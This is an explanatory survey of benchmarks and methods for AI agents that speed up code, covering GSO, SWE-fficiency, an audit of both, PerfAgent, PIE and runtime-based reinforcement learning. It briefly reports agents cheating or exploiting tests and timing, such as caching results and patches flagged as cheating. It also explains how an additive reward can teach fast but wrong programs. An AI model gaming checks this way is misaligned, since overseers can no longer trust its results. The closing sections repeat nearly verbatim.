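SWE-Perf's instructions name the functions to optimise. In SWE-fficiency, the agent has to find the slow code and work out which of the project's tests cover it, which Ma and colleagues regard as a core part of performance engineering. The projects in GSO are Python packages, but according to GSO's website about 60% of the tasks require edits to non-Python code, such as the C code underneath.

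Hidden tests make it harder for a patch that only suits the visible example to succeed. *PerfAgent* (2026), which uses a profiler to guide agents, notes that GSO has hidden tests but SWE-fficiency does not. Sarıkayak and colleagues criticise all three benchmarks for not varying the inputs systematically, because a patch that works on one configuration can fail on another.

One SWE-fficiency task shows how an agent can speed up code and still miss most of the possible gain. The workload compares columns in pandas, a Python library for data tables. The code was slow because it converted the results into general Python objects. The expert's edit removed that conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that applies only when no values are missing, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast. The model's score on the task was 2.3/20.5, or about 0.11.

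### Results on GSO and SWE-fficiency

When *GSO* appeared in May 2025, the best model succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks with one attempt each, and GPT-4o succeeded on none. OpenAI's o3 led in GSO's summer 2025 update, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to the winter 2025 update. By July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, which uses the official run reports, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 with high reasoning effort at 42.4%, and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Some of these averages seem to leave out a few tasks, since 42.4% matches 42 successes in 99 tasks rather than the full 102. GSO's leaderboard also has a column with scores lowered for cheating in the models' patches.

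The best success rate therefore rose about ninefold in just over a year. A patch that fails on GSO can still be useful. For example, an agent that makes a workload nine times as fast gets no credit if the expert made it ten times as fast.

Scores on SWE-fficiency look much worse. In the version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, Ma and colleagues gave 15 models one attempt at each task, with a limit of three hours and 100 actions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, on a scale where the experts score 1. GPT-5 mini scored below 0.04, although the same system fixes 62.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

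GPT-5.2 beat the expert in 52% of the tasks, even though its overall score was only 0.148. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the expert in 43% of the tasks. In another 47% it made the code faster but didn't match the expert, in 9% it broke a test, and in 1% it made the code slower.

The scoring formula explains how both results can be true. If SRᵢ is the agent's speedup on task i divided by the expert's, the score over N tasks is

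$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} 1/\max(SR_i,\, 0.001)}$$

A patch that fails the tests counts as a speedup of 1. On a task where the expert made the code 1,000 times as fast, a failed patch therefore has an SR of 0.001 and adds 1,000 to the sum, compared with 1 for a patch that matches the expert. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and failed this one would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

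The score is a harmonic mean of speedups, so it equals a ratio of total running times if the expert's version of every workload takes equally long. If each of the 498 workloads took one second with the expert's patch, they would take 498 seconds in total, compared with about 2,213 seconds with Claude Opus 4.5's patches. You can't infer much about the typical patch from these totals.

### Testing the reference patches on other machines

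In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Zhi Chen and four colleagues audited all three benchmarks. They ran the 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, all with the same number of virtual cores and amount of memory. Google introduced the oldest type in 2019 and the newest in 2025. Each patch went through three rounds on each type, giving it 12 chances to fail.

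| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Gave a usable result in all 12 runs | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster than the original in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Benchmark's own validity rule met in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf's reference patches barely change the running time of its workloads. The median gain is 0.03%, far smaller than the typical standard deviation between runs of 1.4 percentage points, even though SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. That median is somewhat pessimistic, because SWE-Perf counts only the gain that its statistical test supports. Still, only 48 of the 140 patches met the simpler standard of being faster every time. The auditors think the gains are probably small because SWE-Perf uses existing unit tests, which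 developers didn't write to strain the code.

GSO's low count needs a different interpretation, because most of its reference patches give large speedups, and 91 were faster than the original code in every run. The validity rule requires each selected test to keep a speedup of at least 1.2, which is much harder to do 12 times in a row than once. A task with a 95% chance of meeting the rule in each run would pass all 12 only 54% of the time if the runs were independent. The auditors acknowledge that their strict standard may exclude usable tasks. A reference patch that fails it can still be a real optimisation, but the agent's target then depends on the machine.

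### When two leaderboards disagree

The auditors also compared eight agents that appeared on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards on 30 April 2026. SWE-Perf had no comparable public results. All eight agents used OpenHands, a framework that lets a model edit files and run commands, so the table identifies them by model. The fourth column recalculates the SWE-fficiency score with a floor of 0.5 instead of 0.001, so that one bad task can add at most 2 to the sum.

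| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | Tasks faster than the expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
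| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

The GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of eight agents. GPT-5, for example, is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The number of disagreements fell to 6 when the auditors applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency patches, and rose to 11 when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO patches. The scoring rule therefore accounts for part of the disagreement, and the rest comes from the tasks and from how the agents happened to do on them.

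A few tasks dominate the official SWE-fficiency scores. Depending on the agent, the ten worst tasks out of 498 make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the formula. One task, with an SR of 0.00134, accounts for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum. Without it, the model's score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

With the floor raised to 0.5, six of the eight agents change rank and Claude Opus 4.5 drops from first place to third. The auditors don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor, and a user who can't tolerate a workload that stays a thousand times slower than necessary may well prefer the official rule. But a handful of tasks can produce the difference between a score of 0.155 and one of 0.225, and in this case the agent with the lower score beat the expert more often.

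### Tasks that some agent has already solved

To assess how hard the tasks still are, the audit used patches from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had stayed valid. At least one submission matched or beat the reference patch on 384 tasks (85.3%), and at least one made the code faster than the original on 449. Every task had at least one patch that passed the tests.

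This count is optimistic because it takes the best of ten patches after timing them. Some narrow wins may also be due to measurement noise. Still, a developer with a workload and a test suite could do the same by running several agents and keeping the fastest correct patch.

Of the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert, 9 were in GSO and 57 in SWE-fficiency. The median best patch for these tasks achieved 85.3% of the expert's speedup in GSO and 87.9% in SWE-fficiency. In 32 of the 66, the best patch used the same broad kind of optimisation as the expert, such as a better algorithm or a change in memory use. The auditors conclude that agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough.

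### Whole applications

*Accelerate Bench*, from November 2026, has 32 tasks from scientific applications and student supercomputing competitions, including simulations of the airflow around a wing section and the motion of molecules. It has no reference patches. In each task, the agent has eight hours to make a complete program faster and may change its algorithms, its libraries and the settings used to compile and run it.

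During those eight hours, the agent can call a public test as often as it likes. A separate program then checks and times the final version, typically on four inputs, some of them larger than the public ones or newly generated. If the original program takes time B and the agent's version takes time T, a correct version scores

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{B}\right)$$

which is the share of the running time that the agent saved. A twofold speedup scores 0.5 and a tenfold speedup 0.9. An incorrect program scores 0.

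Sixteen agents attempted each task once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 67.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.4%, GPT-6.1 Sol 49.2% and GPT-6 Astra 47.2%. Tencent's Hy3 had the lowest average, 25.5%. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because it flagged them for cybersecurity or biology content, and these runs count as failures. On the other 29 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 65.6%.

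The agents differed much more in speedup than in correctness. Of the 512 final programs, 472 were correct. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but averaged 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on 28 and averaged 42.5%. The two Claude agents each made the program at least twice as fast on 22 or 23 tasks, and the other fourteen agents each did so on 8 to 17. Nearly a third of the correct programs from those fourteen were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

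One run per agent is too few to order most neighbours in the ranking reliably, since repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for another agent. The order of the top two also depends on the scoring formula. Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher geometric mean speedup than Claude Sonnet 5.5 (3.94 against 3.83), even with Opus's three stopped runs counted as no speedup.

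An analysis of 480 runs by five agents on an earlier version of the benchmark shows why whole applications are difficult to optimise. In one program that simulates quantum circuits, loading certain libraries only when needed gave a speedup of 1.01× by itself, but about 6.4× after another change had sent more of the circuits to a method that doesn't need those libraries. An agent that tested the edit alone could easily have discarded it. In another run, an agent optimised a matrix routine and then discovered that the application never called it. Agents also tuned the compiler and build settings in only 40 of 476 final programs.

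In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how much the results depend on the agent framework, the software around the model. They tested seven combinations of model and framework on 12 correct but deliberately slow programs, which might, for example, jump around in memory or use only one processor core. Hidden tests checked the optimized programs, and the researchers discarded speedups that came from exploiting the test.

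No combination of model and framework was fastest on more than four tasks. GPT-5.5 was fastest on four tasks each in OpenCode and Codex. GLM-5.1 was fastest on none, but it had the highest geometric mean speedup, 9.9, over the ten tasks where it had a valid result. The framework seemed to make a large difference on some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.5 on a text-processing program in OpenCode, but only 1.04 in Claude Code.

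Cui and colleagues conclude that the framework can meaningfully change a model's results. That is plausible, but they ran each combination of model and framework only once per task, and chance seems to play a large part in their results. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made one data-processing program 23.2 times as fast. In a smaller follow-up experiment, its first sessions on that task made the program only 1.65 and 2.39 times as fast. The conditions may not have been identical, but this spread is larger than most of the differences between frameworks.

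The speedups also can't be compared with those on real libraries, because a program that someone has deliberately slowed down is easier to speed up than one that experts have maintained for years.

### Model limits and benchmark limits

The remaining gap between agents and experts is partly an artifact of the benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.155 on SWE-fficiency, but its median patch is slightly faster than the expert's, so the score doesn't reflect its typical patch. SWE-Perf provides little evidence about the gap either way, because so few of its reference patches have a measurable effect.

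But better scoring wouldn't remove the gap. Accelerate Bench doesn't depend on a reference patch, and its 32 unmodified programs, when timed as if they were submissions, all had speedups between 0.92 and 1.02. Noise that small can't explain differences of a factor of two or more between agents. The Claude agents' results also show that larger speedups were possible on many tasks where other agents stopped at a small one.

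Agents often seem to stop optimizing too early. When they fell short of the expert on SWE-fficiency, they had typically used only 30 to 50 of their 100 actions. Ma and colleagues think agents tend to accept the first measurable speedup. The follow-up experiment on PERFOPT-Bench supports this. After an agent had finished, it wrote a summary of what it had tried, and a fresh session continued from there. The fresh session made the program faster in all eight cases, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48, though some of that gain may come from the extra time.

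Agents also often work on the wrong part of the code. Ma and colleagues found that more than 68% of the experts' gains were in functions that the agents never edited, although agents and experts changed the same files more than 55% of the time. Editing a different function isn't always a mistake, since an agent can sometimes get the same speedup elsewhere. But agents did worst on tasks where the expert's speedup was large or the workload ran for a long time. The length of the expert's patch made little difference, which suggests that agents find it harder to locate the right place to edit than to write the edit.

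Another limit is that no single agent consistently found the optimisations in SWE-fficiency, although current models can together find most of them. The best single agents in the audit beat the expert on about half of the SWE-fficiency tasks, while at least one of ten submissions matched or beat the expert on 86% of the tasks that stayed valid. These results only cover models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the newest agents may do better.

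The benchmarks also make the work easier than it is in practice. An agent on GSO or SWE-fficiency starts with a script that someone has already identified as slow. The auditors point out that an engineer at a company usually has to find the slow operation first, using profiles and response times from across a large system. None of the scores reflects whether a maintainer would accept the patch. Ma and colleagues found that agents often added caches shared across a whole module or replaced library functions globally, while the experts made contained changes that were easier to maintain.

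## Improving code by revision, search and fine-tuning on measured examples

A developer with a slow program, a workload and a test suite can use measurements to improve the program as well as score it. The simplest way is to have a model revise the program, while searching through many candidates takes more compute. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the program.

### Revision guided by a profiler

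A running time shows whether an edit made a program faster, but not which part of it is slow. A sampling profiler finds the slow part by interrupting the program at regular intervals and recording which function is running. A function that appears in 80% of the samples takes about 80% of the running time.

*PerfAgent*, from July 2026, describes a system of the same name that builds revision around such a profiler:

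1. The system runs the workload repeatedly for ten seconds while a profiler called py-spy takes 100 samples a second. Unlike Python's built-in profiler, py-spy also covers compiled C code inside libraries.
2. It drops the samples from loading and preparing data and groups the rest by function. A separate call to a model condenses the result into a short summary.
3. An agent reads the summary and edits the code until it submits a patch.
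4. The system rebuilds the code and runs only the tests that the patch affects. If anything fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.
5. If the tests pass, the system measures the speedup, profiles the new version and asks the agent to continue. It times only the first call, because an agent could otherwise store the result and return it on later calls.
6. After five submissions, or when the task's budget of $5 runs out, the system keeps the fastest correct patch.

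One GSO task was to speed up text replacement in NumPy arrays. The agent's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speedups of 1.40 and 2.36. Profiling showed that the code still spent a lot of time creating an object for every array element, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine, which raised the speedup to 5.56. The fourth patch reached 5.87 and the fifth 5.85, so the system kept the fourth.

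The table shows how often GPT-5.1 produced a correct patch with at least 95% of the expert's speedup. It leaves out patches that a detector flagged as cheating. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Feedback after each submission | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (OpenHands, one submission) | 19.6% | 26% |
| Timings | 29.4% | 46% |
| Timings and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
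| Timings and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
| Timings, tests and profiler (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 74% |

PerfAgent doubled the OpenHands score on GSO, but plain retries with timings account for half of that gain. Adding the profiler to those retries added 5 points on GSO and 11 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. When the agent also received test results, the profiler added 19 points on GSO and 28 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. Each configuration ran once, and 5 points on GSO is five tasks, so that difference could be due to chance. But in four of those five tasks the expert had changed compiled code, and a profiler that covers such code should help most there.

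Extra attempts alone don't explain PerfAgent's result. PerfAgent solved 39.2% of GSO tasks at $2.88 per task, while running OpenHands five times and choosing the best patch with the benchmark's own hidden tests solved 26.5% at $11.01 per task. The profiler is less useful to a model that can't act on its output. With Kimi-K2, an older open-weight model, PerfAgent solved only about two more GSO tasks than OpenHands did.

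### When revision breaks correct code

Revision starts from a working program, so any test that fails afterwards fails because of the edit. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, 18% of the OpenHands patches failed the correctness tests. Feedback about speed made little difference to correctness, as retries with timings failed on 20% of tasks and retries with timings and a profiler failed on 17%. Adding test results cut the failures to 7%. PerfAgent's test selection tracks only Python code, so it can miss an error in a compiled part.

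Ambitious edits break more programs. In an experiment with GPT-4 from 2023, Shypula and colleagues asked the model to make C++ programs faster. In one attempt per program, 93% of the rewrites were correct, but only 8% were both correct and at least 10% faster. When they showed the model examples and had it plan a strategy first, the share that were both correct and faster rose to 27%, but the share that were correct fell to 63%. Longer programs were somewhat more likely to break. A developer who keeps the original whenever a rewrite fails loses only the time and computation spent on the attempt, provided that the tests catch the error.

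### Why the fastest candidate looks too fast

Search generates many candidate programs, discards those that fail the tests, times the rest and keeps the fastest. The winner's measured time is usually shorter than its true time. Suppose 16 candidates all take exactly 100 ms, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 ms. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the shortest of the 16 timings is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the true time, or about 96.5 ms. The winner then appears to have a speedup of 1.04 over an average candidate, although all the programs are equally fast.

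Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for candidates that really do differ. Let s be the standard deviation of their true times and e that of the timing errors. With K candidates, the winner's average lead over the average candidate is

$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}, \qquad \text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

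Here κ is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With s = 1 ms, e = 2 ms and 16 candidates, the winner seems 4.0 ms faster than average but is only 0.8 ms faster. Trying more candidates increases both the winner's true lead and the amount by which it is overstated.

The solution is to time the winner again and discard the timing that selected it. The new timings played no part in the choice, so in this example they would average 99.2 ms instead of 96.0 ms. The original program also needs fresh timings because speedup is a ratio, and *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) points out that noise in the baseline can change it considerably. Timing the winner again corrects the reported speedup, but a better candidate may still have lost because its first timing was unusually slow. Timing the best few candidates again makes the choice more reliable, but the final winner then needs another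 set of fresh runs.

Hu and Tang tested this on accuracy rather than running time. They had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 questions, by 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The effect may differ in size for running times, because timing noise consists mostly of delays, but the winner has probably had fewer delays than a baseline timed once.

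### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search uses the best candidates as starting points for the next ones. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, needs instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop in which a model receives programs from a database and writes modified versions, which the system compiles, tests and scores. The system adds only the top-ranked correct versions to the database. It also preserves some variety, for example in program length, so that the search doesn't depend on versions of a single program.

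In its announcement of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a 23% speedup of a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, that multiplies matrices for its Gemini models. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a large saving given how much computing power training uses. The search took days, compared with weeks of expert work for similar kernels. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), whose method also evolves the roles of the agents doing the search, reported a mean speedup of 1.21x over a production GPU kernel across 47 workloads.

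Evolutionary search improves only the code it is set to work on. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent started with a GPU kernel that ran at 0.29 times the speed of the established version. One generation raised this to 0.68, but the search stalled at 0.78 after three more. When the researchers asked where the time was going, the agent profiled the whole call and found that the rest of the gap came from data copies outside the kernel, which no further change to the kernel would have removed. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) combines search with revision by giving the model timings and error logs at every step, but this feedback helps only if the timings cover the slow part of the program.

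### PIE: training on slow and fast programs

PIE (performance-improving edits) is a 2023 dataset by Shypula and colleagues. Its results are for models that are now obsolete, but later systems still use its data. The researchers collected programmers' accepted submissions to contest problems and paired each program with any later one by the same person, for the same problem, that ran more than 10% faster in simulation. This produced 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems and 978 test pairs from 41 other problems.

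Many of these pairs show only a small gain, so a model trained on all of them also learns to make small improvements. The researchers tried three ways around this:

- **Selection.** They kept 4,085 pairs with the largest speedups, at most four per problem.
- **Performance tags.** Each fast program got a tag from 1 to 10 for its rank among the solutions to the same problem, with 10 for the fastest tenth. After training, the researchers asked the model for a program with tag 10.
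- **Synthetic pairs.** GPT-3.5 wrote new programs, and a fine-tuned version of it optimised them. The researchers kept 1,485 pairs with a speedup of at least 5.

The table gives the mean speedup on the test programs. A rewrite that was wrong or slower counts as 1.

| Model and method | One attempt | Fastest of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, planning first, no training | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4, shown four similar pairs, no training | 2.53 | 3.93 |
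| Code Llama 13B, all pairs | 1.52 | 2.71 |
| Code Llama 13B, all pairs with tags | 2.95 | 5.65 |
| GPT-3.5, selected pairs | 2.70 | 6.74 |
| GPT-3.5, selected and synthetic pairs | 3.02 | 6.86 |

The human programmers' improvements in the test set had a mean speedup of 3.66. The best model reached 6.86 when the fastest of its eight attempts was chosen, but only 3.02 with one attempt. Choosing the fastest attempt didn't inflate the 6.86 through timing noise, because simulated times are the same on every run. When the researchers compared the fastest program from any source, the model's best speedup was 9.64 and the humans' was 9.56.

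The tags roughly doubled Code Llama's speedup, but the share of correct programs fell from 55% to 39% with one attempt. The synthetic pairs added little when the model had eight attempts.

In a sample of 120 rewrites, about a third of the changes were to the algorithm, such as replacing recursion with a table of earlier results. Another quarter replaced slow input and output functions with faster ones, which matters less outside contest programs. Ten of the rewrites gained speed by making fixed-size arrays smaller, so they might fail on inputs larger than those in the tests.

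### FasterPy and EffiCoder

In *FasterPy*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) collected more than 60,000 pairs of slow and fast programs from PIE and Mercury and had a model summarise what made each fast version faster. For a new program, the system finds similar slow programs and adds two of these summaries to the model's instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned three small models on 4,000 examples with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

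They tested FasterPy on 752 Python programs from PIE. The table shows the share of programs that each model made at least 10% faster without breaking them:

| Model | Alone | With FasterPy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 20.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex (advice only, no fine-tuning) | 62.8% | 76.1% |

The human reference solutions reached 84.4%. GPT-5.1-Codex did better without help than the small models did with both advice and training. This is the main change since PIE, when general models rarely sped up a program without examples or fine-tuning. How examples are supplied still matters, since GPT-5.1-Codex reached 69.5% with PIE's method of showing similar pairs. SBLLM, an evolutionary search method, reached 75.7%, only three programs fewer than FasterPy.

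Some of FasterPy's data comes from unreliable measurements. The system gives priority to advice from pairs with large speedups, but it calculates the PIE pairs' speedups from recorded processor times, the kind of record that Shypula and colleagues had found too inconsistent to use. Wu and colleagues found that PIE's original timing script for Python included each process's startup time. Three rounds of timing with this script ranked the 752 programs in almost unrelated orders. They replaced it with one that times only the code and gives nearly the same order each time.

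*EffiCoder* trains models to write fast code directly, without starting from a slow program. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had several models solve 65,710 tasks in five programming languages, ran the solutions and kept the most efficient one for each task. They then fine-tuned eight open models on the task descriptions and these solutions.

After training, all eight models wrote faster code on EffiBench, with average running times 17% to 58% lower on the problems that each model solved both before and after. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.16 seconds and pass@1 rose from 44.8% to 57.7%, but peak memory did not change. The speed of the training examples seems to matter. When the researchers trained models on datasets of differing efficiency, the running times of the training code and the generated code had a correlation of 0.97.

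Huang and colleagues also compared EffiCoder's data with PIE's by training Code Llama 7B on each. With EffiCoder's data, pass@1 was 31.1% on HumanEval problems with extra tests, and the solutions took 1.03 times as long as the reference solutions. With PIE's data, the figures were 19.5% and 1.47 times. This is weak evidence that EffiCoder's data is better, because the speed comparison covers only about 16 problems and PIE's pairs train a model to rewrite programs, not to write them from a description.

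### Cost, reference solutions and transfer

Revision and search cost money for every program, while most of the cost of fine-tuning is upfront. PerfAgent costs $2.88 per GSO task, so it saves money only if the code runs enough. At a dollar per machine-hour, a patch that halves the running time recovers that cost over runs that would have taken the original code about six hours. Training on PIE's selected pairs took up to 12 hours on eight GPUs, not counting the simulations that labelled the data. FasterPy's training took about four GPU-hours per model, and its summaries cost $24.71 in total. With GPT-5.1-Codex, FasterPy then costs about 0.4 cents per program, though these programs are far smaller than a GSO codebase.

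Revision and search do not need a reference solution. The original program provides the baseline time and, when run on new inputs, the expected outputs. Without a reference, it is hard to decide when to stop, because nobody knows how much faster the program could be. PIE needs pairs of human-written programs, but only for training. EffiCoder avoids the need for these pairs by using search to produce its own training examples, but those examples cannot be faster than the best program its models wrote.

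Revision and search measure each new program, so they reveal a failed optimisation immediately, at least on the measured workload. In three of the seven GSO tasks where OpenHands matched the expert and PerfAgent did not, PerfAgent's patch was fast on the given workload but slower on the hidden ones. A fine-tuned model instead has to apply what it learned from other programs. PIE tested its models on new problems, but these were the same kind of contest problem as the training data.

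There is little evidence that these gains carry over to other kinds of code. On DS-1000, a set of data science tasks, EffiCoder's training cut running times by only 0.8% and 4.5% for the two models tested. Before training, their programs took only 1% and 5% longer than the references, so there was little room to improve. With FasterPy's advice, GPT-5.1-Codex improved 32.4% of C++ programs, up from 29.6%. This gain was much smaller than in Python, although even the human references were at least 10% faster in only 46% of cases. All these programs are short, so the results don't show whether a fine-tuned model would find the slow function in a large codebase.

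In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used problems from CodeContests, which come with many human solutions, and scored models with a percentile threshold. At p50, a program counts as a success only if it is correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. At p30, it has to be correct and in the fastest 30%, while p100 measures only correctness. All the scores below are pass@1 with these thresholds.

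They first trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by giving correct programs a higher reward for a shorter average running time. The p50 score was at best 18.9%, compared with 18.0% for a model rewarded only for correctness.

The tests were too short for the reward to work. Human solutions took 88 milliseconds on average, and 99% of the runs finished within 463 milliseconds. When the researchers timed stored solutions again, the new measurements differed from the old ones by a constant 53 milliseconds. That is 60% of an 88-millisecond run but only 4% of a 1.3-second run.

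They therefore built a new dataset, DMC-Optim. For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept a test only if the human solutions produced the same output. They also removed mislabelled solutions and unsuitable problems, which reduced the number of problems from 12,275 to 2,723. The final dataset has 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 larger tests for measuring speed.

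A problem is useful for this kind of training only if its correct solutions differ in speed. The researchers required the human solutions' average times to have a coefficient of variation of at least 0.3. The share of problems that met this condition was at most 3.8% with the original tests and 48.2% with the new ones. That left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. Using problems that failed the condition instead cut one model's p30 score by 43.5%.

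Longer tests alone did not fix the simple time reward. With the new tests, it produced a slightly higher p50 score than a reward for correctness alone (21.7% against 20.6%), but a lower p100 score, which measures correctness (43.1% against 46.9%).

### An isolated timing service

Where the programs run matters as much as the tests. Running them on the machines that already run the model during training is convenient, but the other work on those machines disturbs the timing. When the researchers reran unchanged programs there, each program's rank among the human solutions changed by an average of 41.2 percentile points.

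## Running time as a reward in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on measured examples teaches a model to imitate programs that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and training makes the better ones more likely, so the model can in principle find optimisations that no example contains. Most reinforcement learning for code rewards a program only for passing the tests. The simplest ways of adding running time to the reward either gain little speed or make the model's programs less likely to be correct.

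### Rewards relative to a group

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of programs, for example 8 or 16. A tester runs them and gives each program i a reward Rᵢ. The program's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training then makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict what reward to expect, while GRPO simply uses the group's mean. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards scientific code for its measured speed, notes that this suits optimisation well, because the model learns to write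 better code than in its other attempts.

Suppose a group has four programs. One prints a fixed wrong answer and finishes before any human solution would. The other three are correct, and their running times are at the 80th, 45th and 20th percentile of human times, where lower is faster. An additive reward might give half a point for correctness and up to half a point for speed:

$$R = 0.5\,c + 0.5\,(1 - q)$$

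Here c is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the percentile as a fraction. An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a program that is correct and in the top 30% for speed, and 0 to every other program.

| Program | Additive reward | Difference from mean | All-or-nothing reward | Difference from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, faster than all humans | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
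| Correct, 80th percentile | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correct, 45th percentile | 0.78 | +0.08 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correct, 20th percentile | 0.90 | +0.21 | 1 | +0.75 |

The additive rule gives the fast wrong program almost as much reward as the slow correct one. In this group both are below average, so training discourages both. But if the problem is harder and the other three programs are also wrong, and slow (at the 90th percentile), they get 0.05 each. The mean is then 0.16 and the fast wrong program is far above it, so training teaches the model to write programs that finish quickly without solving the problem.

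The all-or-nothing rule never rewards a wrong program, but it also gives no reward to the correct program at the 45th percentile. On the harder problem, all four programs get 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### Tests long enough to time

The most detailed study of such rewards, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), used problems from the CodeContests collection, which come with many human solutions. It scores models with a percentile threshold. At p50, a program succeeds only if it is correct and ranks in the faster half of the human solutions. At p30, it must rank in the fastest 30%, and p100 measures correctness alone. The study's scores below are pass@1 at these thresholds.

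The first approach gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, a higher reward for correct programs with shorter average running times. Its p50 score was at best 18.9%, compared with 18.0% when the reward was for correctness alone.

The tests were too short for this to work. Human solutions took 88 milliseconds on average, and 99% of the runs finished within 463 milliseconds. When the researchers timed stored solutions again, they found a constant shift of 53 milliseconds from the original measurements, which is 60% of an 88-millisecond run but 4% of a 1.3-second run.

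They therefore built a new dataset, DMC-Optim. For each problem, a language model wrote ten input generators, and the researchers drew 15 candidate tests from each. They kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on the output. They also removed mislabelled solutions and unsuitable problems, which reduced the number of problems from 12,275 to 2,723. The resulting dataset has 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 larger tests for measuring speed.

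A problem is useful for this kind of training only if its correct solutions differ in speed. The researchers required the human solutions' average times to have a coefficient of variation of at least 0.3. At most 3.8% of the problems met this condition with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the new ones. That left 1,302 problems, about 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. Training on problems that did not meet the condition cut one model's p30 score by 43.5%.

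Longer tests alone were not enough to fix the simple time reward. With the new tests, it produced a p50 score of 21.7% and a p100 score of 43.1%, compared with 20.6% and 46.9% for a reward based on correctness alone. Rewarding shorter times therefore raised the p50 score by about one point but lowered correctness by almost four points.

### An isolated timing service

Where the programs run matters as much as the tests. It is convenient to use the machines that already run the model during training, but their other work disturbs the timing. When the researchers reran unchanged programs there, a program's rank among the human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. A program at the 20th percentile could therefore easily appear in the slower half.

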